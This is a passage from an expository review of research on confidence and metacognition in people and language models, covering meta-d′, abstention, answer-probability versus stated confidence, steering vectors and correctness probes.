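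A low ratio also does not show where the information was lost. If the person from the earlier example, who says "sure" when |d| is above 1, instead has a cut-off that jumps at random between 0.5 and 1.5, they still say "sure" for 59 percent of their right answers, but for 23 percent of their wrong ones instead of 14. Meta-d′ falls from 2 to about 1.55 and the ratio to 0.78, even though their private confidence is as good as before. Fleming and colleagues recognise this possibility, and suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex might help keep such cut-offs stable.

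### Adjusting the report to a partner

To study reporting separately, researchers need to change what people report without changing what they privately believe. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* did this with 28 people. On each trial, they judged whether dots were moving left or right, learned which of four partners they had, and then reported their confidence from 1 to 6. The pair's answer was the one reported with higher confidence. Because participants learned who their partner was after making their choice, this information could not affect the evidence behind the choice.

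The partners were simulations, all as accurate as the participant but with different average levels of confidence. The best strategy was to match the partner's average. A participant who always reported more confidence than their partner would decide every trial, even when only the partner was right, and one who always reported less would never get to correct the partner's mistakes. Participants therefore had a reason to overstate their confidence with some partners and understate it with others, and they did. Their reported confidence rose with the strength of the motion and, independently, with the partner's average confidence.

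The researchers used fMRI to record brain activity when the partner's identity appeared. They focused on three prefrontal areas, two in the anterior cingulate cortex near the midline and one in the lateral frontal pole, toward the outer side of the very front of the brain. Activity in the lateral frontal pole rose with motion strength and was also higher for the least and most confident partners, who required the largest adjustments. The perigenual anterior cingulate, where activity had tracked private confidence in Bang and Fleming's earlier work, responded to motion strength but not to the partner.

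To estimate what each person would have reported without a partner, they fitted a model to reports from an earlier session, using motion strength, response time and the partner, and then removed the partner's influence. Activity in all three areas followed this estimate of private confidence. Only the dorsal anterior cingulate also followed the number people gave, and that signal peaked a few seconds later. The cingulate's coupling with the lateral frontal pole was stronger when the report differed more from the private estimate, especially when people understated their confidence.

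These results support a separate reporting stage, in which the lateral frontal pole helps convert private confidence into a report that suits the listener. But the evidence is correlational, and the estimate of private confidence comes from people's earlier reports. Activity in the lateral frontal pole also did not track the final reported number once the analysis accounted for private confidence, so the evidence for its role is its response to the partners and its coupling with the cingulate.

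The study also allows another explanation of the lesion results. Damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex might disrupt the conversion of confidence into a rating and leave private confidence intact. The wobbling cut-off shows that this could lower the ratio. But the seven patients used the same six-point scale for words as for dots, and their ratings for words were close to ideal. A general problem with reporting should have affected both sets of ratings, so this explanation works only if the brain converts the two kinds of confidence into ratings separately.

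### Efficiency and caution in language models

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, applied meta-d′ to three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model read one sentence at a time, chose between two answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The three tasks were to judge whether the sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it.

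The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so each model's confidence tracked its accuracy on every task, but less closely than its answers showed was possible. On the sentiment task, DeepSeek's ratio was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's. Mistral's ratio on that task was 0.13 and 0.20 higher than on the other two, so a score from one task may not carry over to another.

The missing-word task shows why the correction for ability matters. GPT-5 was much better than the other two models at finding the missing word, with a d′ more than twice that of either, and an uncorrected measure such as AUROC would tend to favour it for that reason alone. Its ratio was also higher, but Servajean and Servajean found the difference too uncertain to call meaningful, so GPT-5 may have been no better at using its evidence to judge its own answers.

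These ratios look similar to the 0.88 of the healthy people who judged dots, but the tasks differ too much to rank the models against people. The sentiment scores may also be too low. The correct answers in that task are human labels, and the models disagreed with them so rarely (d′ was above 3) that even a few doubtful labels could account for a good share of the apparent errors. A model that gave high confidence ratings to its answers on those sentences would seem to lack insight. The missing-word task does not have this problem, because the researchers deleted the words and so know the correct answers.

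In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean asked for no ratings. They tested whether the models became more cautious when the prompt attached a high risk to one of the two answers. The measure is the criterion

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is how often the model gives a certain answer when it is correct and F is how often it gives that answer when it is wrong. A positive c means that the model needs stronger evidence before giving that answer. For example, a model with a d′ of 2 and a c of zero gives the answer in 84 percent of the cases where it is correct and 16 percent of those where it is wrong. If c rises to 0.6, these fall to 66 and 5 percent.

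GPT-5 shifted its criterion by a large amount in every task, to beyond 0.6 in the direction that made it more cautious about the risky answer. The other two models also mostly shifted in the right direction, but some of their changes were small or statistically uncertain.

A model could shift its c without using its uncertainty, simply by avoiding the answer that the prompt calls risky. The effect on d′ helps to show whether it used its uncertainty. Suppose the model with a d′ of 2 switched 30 percent of its risky answers to the safe one at random. Its c would rise from 0 to 0.5, but its d′ would drop to 1.45, because it would switch answers with strong evidence as often as those with weak evidence. In 19 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions, d′ did not change significantly, which suggests that the models mostly switched the answers for which they had the least evidence. GPT-5 was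 a partial exception on the missing-word task, where its d′ differed by as much as 41 percent between conditions.

The models Servajean and Servajean tested were more cautious than GPT-4o or Gemma were when Kumaran's team gave them a numerical threshold for abstaining, at least in the sense that a plain warning reliably shifted their behaviour in the intended direction. But a warning calls only for more caution, while a threshold of 70 percent specifies how much, and Servajean and Servajean did not test whether the size of each shift suited the risk.

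### A model's own answer and another's advice

People's reports of confidence change with their partner, and a model's confidence also changes with what it reads about its own answer and other opinions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then asked each question again, either showing Gemma its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also either gave or withheld an answer attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The team invented this other model so they could control whether its answer agreed with Gemma's.

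The team measured answer-probability confidence rather than stated confidence, always for the option Gemma chose first. Hiding the first answer allowed a comparison that is impossible with people, because they remember what they chose. Gemma changed its answer on 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average, although this gave it no new information about the city.

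Advice had a lopsided effect. An ideal observer would combine its own confidence p with opposing advice of accuracy a as follows:

new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model's confidence is 0.8 and it receives opposing advice that is 70 percent accurate, its confidence should fall to 0.63. On average, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would take it to about 0.37 and reverse the choice. Supporting advice raised Gemma's confidence by 1.1 times the ideal amount, which is almost exactly right.

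The same formula implies that an observer should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77 when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50 percent, 0.92 when it was 60 percent and 0.96 when it was 70 percent. Gemma therefore often followed an adviser whose stated accuracy was no better than chance.

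The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal, on average. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma was shown both its own answer and opposing advice, the two biases had opposite effects on its confidence, and it was only slightly overconfident. A test that used only this combination could make the model look nearly rational.

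Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of showing Gemma its own answer. When they asked which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong answer as Gemma's own, Gemma changed it 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answer, so it was not just copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a question it could always get right. The bias was as strong for invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it was not caused by a preference for information in the prompt over knowledge in the weights.

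Attribution mattered most, as the bias disappeared when the prompt presented the visible answer as another model's. This counts against a rational explanation. In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, a person's own choice can be a legitimate clue to evidence that their confidence system lacks. But another model's answer should be at least as good a clue, since that model might have information that Gemma lacks. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible, and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. The team could not check o1-preview for this overweighting because OpenAI does not release its logits.

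*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six more recent models with public weights. The models gave up to 26 percent higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user, across three ways of eliciting confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence reduced the bias and improved calibration without retraining.

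### Noise, bias and social adjustment

People's reports can differ from their private confidence because of noise. A person's use of the scale drifts from trial to trial, so the ratings lose information that the private signal still has. Something partly similar happens in models. Gemma's ratings of the same answers varied considerably when researchers rearranged the prompt. The ratios that Servajean and Servajean found could also reflect this kind of loss, but their study measured only the models' ratings, so it cannot show whether the internal signal was poor or the models reported a good signal poorly.

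A report can also be biased, meaning consistently too high or too low. Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent overconfidence in people can be the best policy given the rewards at stake. They suggest that models are overconfident partly because they are trained on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound confident. Gemma's bias toward its own answer is different because it appeared in the answer probabilities themselves, so even a perfectly faithful report of them would be overconfident. A stated number may also depend on something other than the chance of being correct, such as how readily the model commits to its answer.

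Of these cases, social adjustment has the weakest counterpart in models. Participants in the fMRI study kept one estimate and reported another, depending on who was listening. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o changed their stated confidence in line with stereotypes when told to answer as an expert, a layman or a member of a demographic group. This resembles social adjustment, but the model is given the persona before it answers, so the persona could change the internal estimate as well as the report.

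Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, come closer. They had ten models hold 60 debates and rate their chances of winning after each round, and found that what a model wrote in a private scratchpad sometimes differed from the rating it gave. But the scratchpad is also text that the model produces, so the study compares two reports rather than a report with an internal signal.

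The experiments on the post-answer state suggest a stricter test. A researcher could introduce the listener only after the model's answer and the newline that follows it, as participants in the fMRI study met their partner only after choosing. The post-answer state would then be identical for every listener. If the stated confidence still varied with the listener, the difference would have to arise in the later steps that turn this state into a number.

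## Whether a model's stated confidence follows correctness or commitment

A model's stated confidence might follow how likely its answer is to be correct, or how ready the model is to commit to that answer. The two usually go together, since a good model commits to the answers most likely to be right. Telling them apart requires measuring both on the same answers, as Kumaran (2026) does in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

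### Rating an answer, then giving or withholding it

In the experiment, the model first answers a question. In a separate run, it receives the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using the ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third run, it receives the question and answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. This last prompt does not include the rating, so the model cannot simply match its decision to the rating.

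Kumaran tested eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice because it was run both with and without written reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen answered four-option factual questions (SimpleQA) and ten-option science questions (MMLU-Pro) without reasoning first, and also gave ratings from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-Oss-120B and Qwen reasoned before answering and were also tested on two sets of expert-level questions, SuperGPQA-hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

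For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model gives has higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withholds. If this is higher than the AUROC for correctness, confidence predicts whether the model will answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

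The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. The gap for answer-probability confidence averaged close to zero. The table gives the AUROCs behind these gaps for the models that answered immediately, using the ten-class ratings.

| Model and questions | Stated, correctness | Stated, abstention | Answer probability, correctness | Answer probability, abstention |
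|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
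| Average | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

On average, the two signals predict abstention about equally well. Stated confidence has the larger gap mainly because it is worse at predicting correctness. It follows commitment more than correctness, as the paper's title says, but it does not predict commitment especially well.

The gap does not depend on one prompt wording. The standard prompt warned the model that some questions had no correct option and told it to be careful. Without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35 percent of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72 percent, but the gaps for stated confidence were about as large as with the standard prompt.

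### Why a gap alone proves little

A signal can have a large gap even if it contains only evidence about the answer. The observer in the moving-dots example is right 84 percent of the time and bases confidence on |d|. This confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, because noise sometimes produces strong evidence for the wrong direction. If the observer withholds every judgement with |d| below 1, then |d| predicts withholding perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is +0.20, larger than the average for the language models.

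The models' decisions to withhold answers were also only weakly related to correctness. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 14.1 percent of its right answers and 16.9 percent of its wrong ones. A signal that matched those decisions exactly would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51.

### Removing what the two signals share

Kumaran therefore compared two accounts of stated confidence. On one account, it is a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer. On the other, it also contains a component that is related to the decision but not to correctness. To separate them, Kumaran used answer-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence and fitted a straight line:

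stated confidence = α + β × answer-probability confidence + remainder

The remainder is the part of stated confidence that answer probability cannot account for. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence, the remainder should predict neither abstention nor correctness. Across the eight rows of the table, its median AUROC was 0.64 for predicting abstention and 0.49 for predicting correctness.

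When Kumaran did the reverse, removing from answer probability what it shared with the class ratings, what remained still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). In these models, answer probability therefore contains information about correctness that the ratings lack, and the ratings seem to add little or none beyond it.

On SimpleQA, the remainder kept about 90 percent of the rating's above-chance ability to predict abstention in Gemma 4, but only 17 percent in GPT-4o.

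In several cases the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with a lower remainder were more often right. The method itself can produce this reversal, which Kumaran treats as further evidence against the first account. On MMLU-Pro, 292 of Gemma 4's 296 valid ratings on the 0–100 scale were 100. Subtracting a multiple of the answer probability from a nearly constant rating leaves mostly the negative of that probability, which ranks the answers in reverse. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.795 on this benchmark, so its reverse would score 0.205, close to the remainder's 0.215.

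The class ratings vary more, so the distortion should be milder for them. A joint regression, which avoids this problem, also supports Kumaran's main conclusion. Answer probability alone accounted for 42 to 87 percent of the variation in correctness that all the signals together could explain, while the class ratings alone accounted for 0.2 to 13 percent.

But the test cannot distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief about correctness. Suppose a model combines good evidence and an error, such as a tendency to overrate answers on familiar topics, into a single estimate of whether it is right. It uses this estimate both to rate the answer and to decide whether to give it. When a researcher removes the good evidence, the error remains and affects both. If the evidence and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, and the model withholds the lower half of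 its answers, the error alone will predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. Kumaran found this pattern, but here it arises without a separate commitment signal.

Kumaran's first account avoids this result only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence follows what the model does more than whether it is right. The data support that claim for the models that answered immediately, but don't show why it holds.

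### Reasoning models and the missing truth signal

The test also works only if answer probability is a good measure of the evidence. In reasoning models it often isn't, because the probabilities become extreme by the time the model answers. As in the earlier experiments on visual tasks, Kumaran cut the reasoning off early, at 95 percent of its length for SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. For SuperGPQA-hard, the models often hadn't settled on an answer by that point, so Kumaran read the probabilities after the reasoning ended.

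These measurements were available for only seven of the sixteen combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability in four of those seven. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence alone accounted for 94 percent of the explained variation in correctness, and answer probability alone for 0.3 percent. The models that answered immediately showed the opposite pattern.

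The decision–truth gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Stated confidence can have a large gap and still help predict correctness. GPT-Oss-120B's ratings on MMLU-Pro predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96 and correctness with 0.78, which is better than any of the stated ratings in the table. There is good evidence that reasoning models' stated confidence has a gap, but little evidence that it lacks information about correctness.

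### Seeing the answer twice

The prompts for the rating and the decision also both show the model its own answer, labelled "Your previous answer", whereas Kumaran measured the answer probabilities before the answer was in the text.

Models favour answers presented as their own, as Kumaran and colleagues found with questions about latitudes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that presenting answers this way raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of the token "true", and by 27 points when models chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

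An equal boost to every answer could not explain the decision–truth gap, because it would leave the answers' ranking unchanged. But a larger boost to some answers could raise both their confidence ratings and the model's likelihood of giving them, whether or not they are right. A researcher could test this by attributing the answer to another model in the rating prompt only, or by measuring the answer's probability again with the answer shown in the prompt.

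### The decision inside Gemma 4

Kumaran then looked at the post-answer state, which Kumaran and colleagues had shown to influence stated confidence in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, this is the state at the marker that ends the model's turn. Kumaran recorded it for 2,000 SimpleQA questions, before the model saw the prompt about withholding. He then trained one probe to predict the model's later decision about withholding and another to predict whether its answer was correct.

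The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe scored 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears after the question but before any prompt for a decision.

Together, answer probability and the two kinds of stated confidence predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82 and correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. The post-answer state therefore adds information about what the model will do, but not about whether its answer is correct.

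Results for Gemma 3 27B were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64. The probe's advantage over the combined confidence signals for Gemma 3's decisions is probably about 0.15. Kumaran reports an AUROC of 0.65 for those signals, which would make the advantage 0.30, but the class ratings alone reach 0.79 in the main analysis.

The probe that predicts the model's decision has an advantage over the one that predicts correctness. With greedy decoding, the decision depends only on the model's weights and the text, so the information needed to predict it must be in the model, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may never have learned. Even a model that acted on an imperfect estimate of correctness would have internal activity that predicts its decisions better than it predicts correctness.

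Kumaran also found that the two probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.01, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. This suggests that the state represents the decision and correctness separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence. However, unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, and noise in the fitted weights pushes the similarity towards zero.

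Gemma 4's answers formed two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7 percent of the answers, close to the 15.3 percent that the model withheld. The state therefore looks more like a nearly made choice than a smooth scale of confidence.

### Steering with the part specific to stated confidence

To test whether this activity affects the decision, Kumaran built two steering vectors from post-answer states. One was the average state for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence minus the average for the 100 with the lowest. The other used answer probability in the same way. The two vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so Kumaran removed the overlap:

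v_specific = v_stated − (v_stated · u) u

where u is the answer-probability vector scaled to a length of 1. The result is at right angles to the answer-probability vector.

Kumaran tested this vector on 200 questions not used to build it, adding it to the model's state at the last token of the withholding prompt and scaling it to 12 percent of that state's length. Steering toward low confidence raised abstention above its unsteered level across layers 31 to 40. Steering toward high confidence lowered abstention by less, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld few answers without steering.

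In the earlier abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues built their vector from runs where the model could decline to answer. This design fixes that weakness by using a vector from a stage without that option.

The baseline was no steering. A random vector of the same size would have been a stricter control, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation because the two directions had opposite effects. The part specific to answer probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both kinds of activity.

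The same test was not possible in Gemma 3 because its vectors for stated confidence and answer probability overlapped too much, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 32. The separation in Gemma 4 may therefore not be typical of language models.

### Hedging, abstaining and the cost of errors

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) also connects what a model says with what it does, but for a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and not for numerical ratings. The model was given short puzzles in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out either one box or two. When the text ruled out only one, the model should have written that the pencil "might" be in a given box, answered "I don't know", or given a low confidence rating, depending on the prompt. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when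 it should have used "might", 27 percent when it should have answered "I don't know", and 80 percent when it should have given a low rating.

Mazzaccara and colleagues used a transcoder, a tool that breaks a layer's computation into simpler features, to find 20 that made words such as "might" more likely. Tripling the strength of these features corrected about 32 of the 34 errors in wording and 30 of the 82 errors in abstention, but only 1 of the 241 errors in the ratings. Hedging and abstaining therefore share part of their mechanism in this model. The ratings were hard to change because the model already gave the top score a probability of 0.95 on average. They may also have measured something other than certainty about where the pencil is, since a model can give full confidence to the statement that it *might* be in the blue box.

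Commitment in Kumaran's sense is also not a careful weighing of costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer cost λ points. Answering then pays only if the probability of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.91. At 76 percent confidence, answering has an expected loss of 0.24 × 10 − 0.76 = 1.64 points.

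Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 and found that neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode stated an average confidence of 0.76, but its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 12 percent of the time. It kept answering when that policy was to abstain.

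These results are compatible with Kumaran's, because AUROC measures only ranking. Stated confidence can show which answers a model would withhold first under a given prompt, even if the model does not withhold more answers when errors are penalized more heavily.

### Three meanings of "diverge"

When researchers say that a model's stated confidence diverges from its internal signals, they can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence: the stated confidence contains different information, it uses a different scale, or the model says something that conflicts with those signals.

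Suppose a model's internal confidence in two answers is 0.4 and 0.6. If it states 0.6 and 0.8, it is too confident in both but ranks them correctly, and subtracting 0.2 from each stated number would fix the error. If it states 0.6 and 0.4, the average is right but the ranking is reversed, and no correction that keeps the order of the stated numbers can fix it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, measured both problems in 30 models with public weights. Across individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability averaged 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, but that figure is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The correlation across individual questions was weak partly because many models gave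 nearly all their answers high ratings and high probabilities, leaving little variation to compare.

Instruction-tuned models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 for stated confidence, compared with 0.19 for models without that training. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o's class ratings on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.24, and its answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.02. But only the probabilities had been corrected, by temperature scaling, so correcting the ratings too might easily remove much of that difference.

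The third meaning concerns honesty more directly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a model's uncertainty faithful when its words match its internal state, whether or not its answer is correct. The paper measures that state by how likely the model is to give conflicting answers. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and says it is certain would therefore be faithful but badly calibrated.

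*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a common score for a response of L sentences:

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

where decisiveness is how certain each sentence sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. In the example with two answers, stating 0.6 and 0.8 gives a score of 0.8, and so does stating 0.6 and 0.4. The score therefore mixes differences in scale with differences in information, and a low value does not by itself show that a model has contradicted its own judgement.

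The evidence supports a difference in scale between a model's internal and stated confidence and, for models that answer immediately, a difference in information too. It does not establish that the two contradict each other. Answer probability measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others, which need not be the estimate behind its stated confidence. The post-answer state is a better candidate for that estimate, but it helps produce the confidence rating. In Gemma 4, it also predicts correctness no better than the outward signals combined, so there is no sign of a more accurate internal estimate that those signals miss.

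A model comes closest to contradicting itself when it rates an answer highly and then withholds it. Even then, Kumaran's standard withholding prompt included a warning that the right option might be missing, and the rating prompt did not, so the model may have had a reason for doubt when deciding whether to answer that it lacked when giving its rating.

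## Reading internal uncertainty with probes and correcting the stated number

If a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, a researcher could try to read its uncertainty from its internal activity and correct the stated number to match. Neuroscientists have shown that a person's uncertainty can be read from brain activity.

### Decoding uncertainty from the visual cortex

Researchers used fMRI to scan 32 people as they looked at striped patches for 1.5 seconds each. After a six-second pause, the participants turned a bar to match the angle of the stripes, then rated their confidence on a continuous scale. The researchers recorded activity in V1, V2 and V3, areas that handle the early stages of visual processing in the cortex. Their decoder was a statistical model of how this activity depends on the angle of the stripes and varies from trial to trial. It used Bayes' rule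 to calculate a probability for every possible angle from the activity on a single trial. A narrower probability curve means that fewer angles fit the activity well. People reported higher confidence when the curve was narrower.

The width of the decoder's curve still predicted confidence after the researchers removed the effect of the stripes' angle. This check mattered because people see nearly vertical and nearly horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones, so a decoder that merely detected slanted stripes could have predicted low confidence without measuring the person's uncertainty. Confidence was not significantly related to the overall strength of the brain response, eye position or blinks, which might have indicated lapses of attention. The researchers fitted the decoder to the angles of the stripes, not to the confidence ratings, so it could not have learned other clues to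 confidence.

The decoded uncertainty is a rough measure. Its correlation with how much people's bar settings varied was only 0.13, and 0.10 after the researchers accounted for the angle. Some of this uncertainty probably reflects noise in the scan unrelated to what the person saw.

### From asking a model to probing it

Researchers usually train correctness probes for language models on right and wrong answers, so a probe can learn anything that correlates with being right, including how easy the question is.

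In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of the token "True" as a measure of a model's confidence in its own answer. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's internal activity as it processed true and false statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that this network could classify statements about subjects absent from its training data, and that simpler linear probes later did about as well.

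Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed when statements contained the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which some early-layer probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near zero on negated ones. This means they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

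Another method, semantic entropy, needs no information about which answers are right. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the researcher computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers with meaning c.

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. The seven Canberra answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. If the three "Sydney" answers had been "The capital is Canberra" instead, the semantic entropy would be zero. An entropy computed from the exact wording would be 1.09 in both cases, because it treats every rewording as a different answer.

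Generating and comparing ten answers is slow, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity. These probes are more like the decoder in the imaging study than correctness probes are, because neither they nor the decoder learn from examples of right and wrong answers. But they measure how consistent a model is, and a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" all ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues found that correctness probes far outperformed semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, where models are often consistently wrong. On ordinary questions, the two methods performed about equally well.

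### Whether correctness probes transfer

A correctness probe can score well without detecting any estimate of correctness in the model. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of geography questions and 40 percent of chemistry questions right, and a test has equal numbers of both. A probe that detected only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.77. It would be useless on a test of history questions. Researchers therefore train a probe on one set of questions and test it on another.

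Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the residual stream at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for two of the models. It also gives AUROCs for the larger model's stated confidence and for a classifier given only a different model's numerical summary of the question's text.

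| Test questions | Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence, 70B | Question text, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths problems | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

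The probes transferred well to other factual questions and even to simple arithmetic, but not to multi-step school maths problems. The 70B model's stated confidence was better than its probe on both kinds of maths.

On trivia, the classifier given only the question text beat the probe for five of the six models. Much of the probes' signal on trivia could therefore reflect how hard the question looks. The probes' advantage on new factual questions is better evidence that they detect something about the model itself.

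Probes can transfer poorly even between similar datasets. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the errors of Gemma 3 4B. When they moved a probe from one set of medical questions to another, its average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558. For questions about a given passage, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Between medical questions and passage questions, transfer was at chance, with average AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.489.

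Training the probe on several medical datasets at once raised its AUROC on a new one to 0.627, and using only 250 of the 2,560 dimensions raised it further to 0.689. But 250 randomly chosen dimensions reached 0.677, so most of the second gain came from making the probe smaller, which makes it less likely to learn patterns specific to its training data.

Whether mixed training helps across different tasks is less clear. Cho and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another, and 0.73 to 0.91 after joint training on several. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six of seven tasks did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly. When the mix included the test task, the probe did nearly as well as one trained only on that task. Mixed training therefore seems to help most when the mix includes the kind of question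 the probe will be used on.

Better training labels can also help. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. An ordinary probe can succeed by detecting length if right answers tend to be shorter. Length doesn't help this probe, because half of the right answers are followed by "True" and half by "False". Probes trained this way on trivia scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, though the two kinds of probe read different tokens, which might explain part of the difference.

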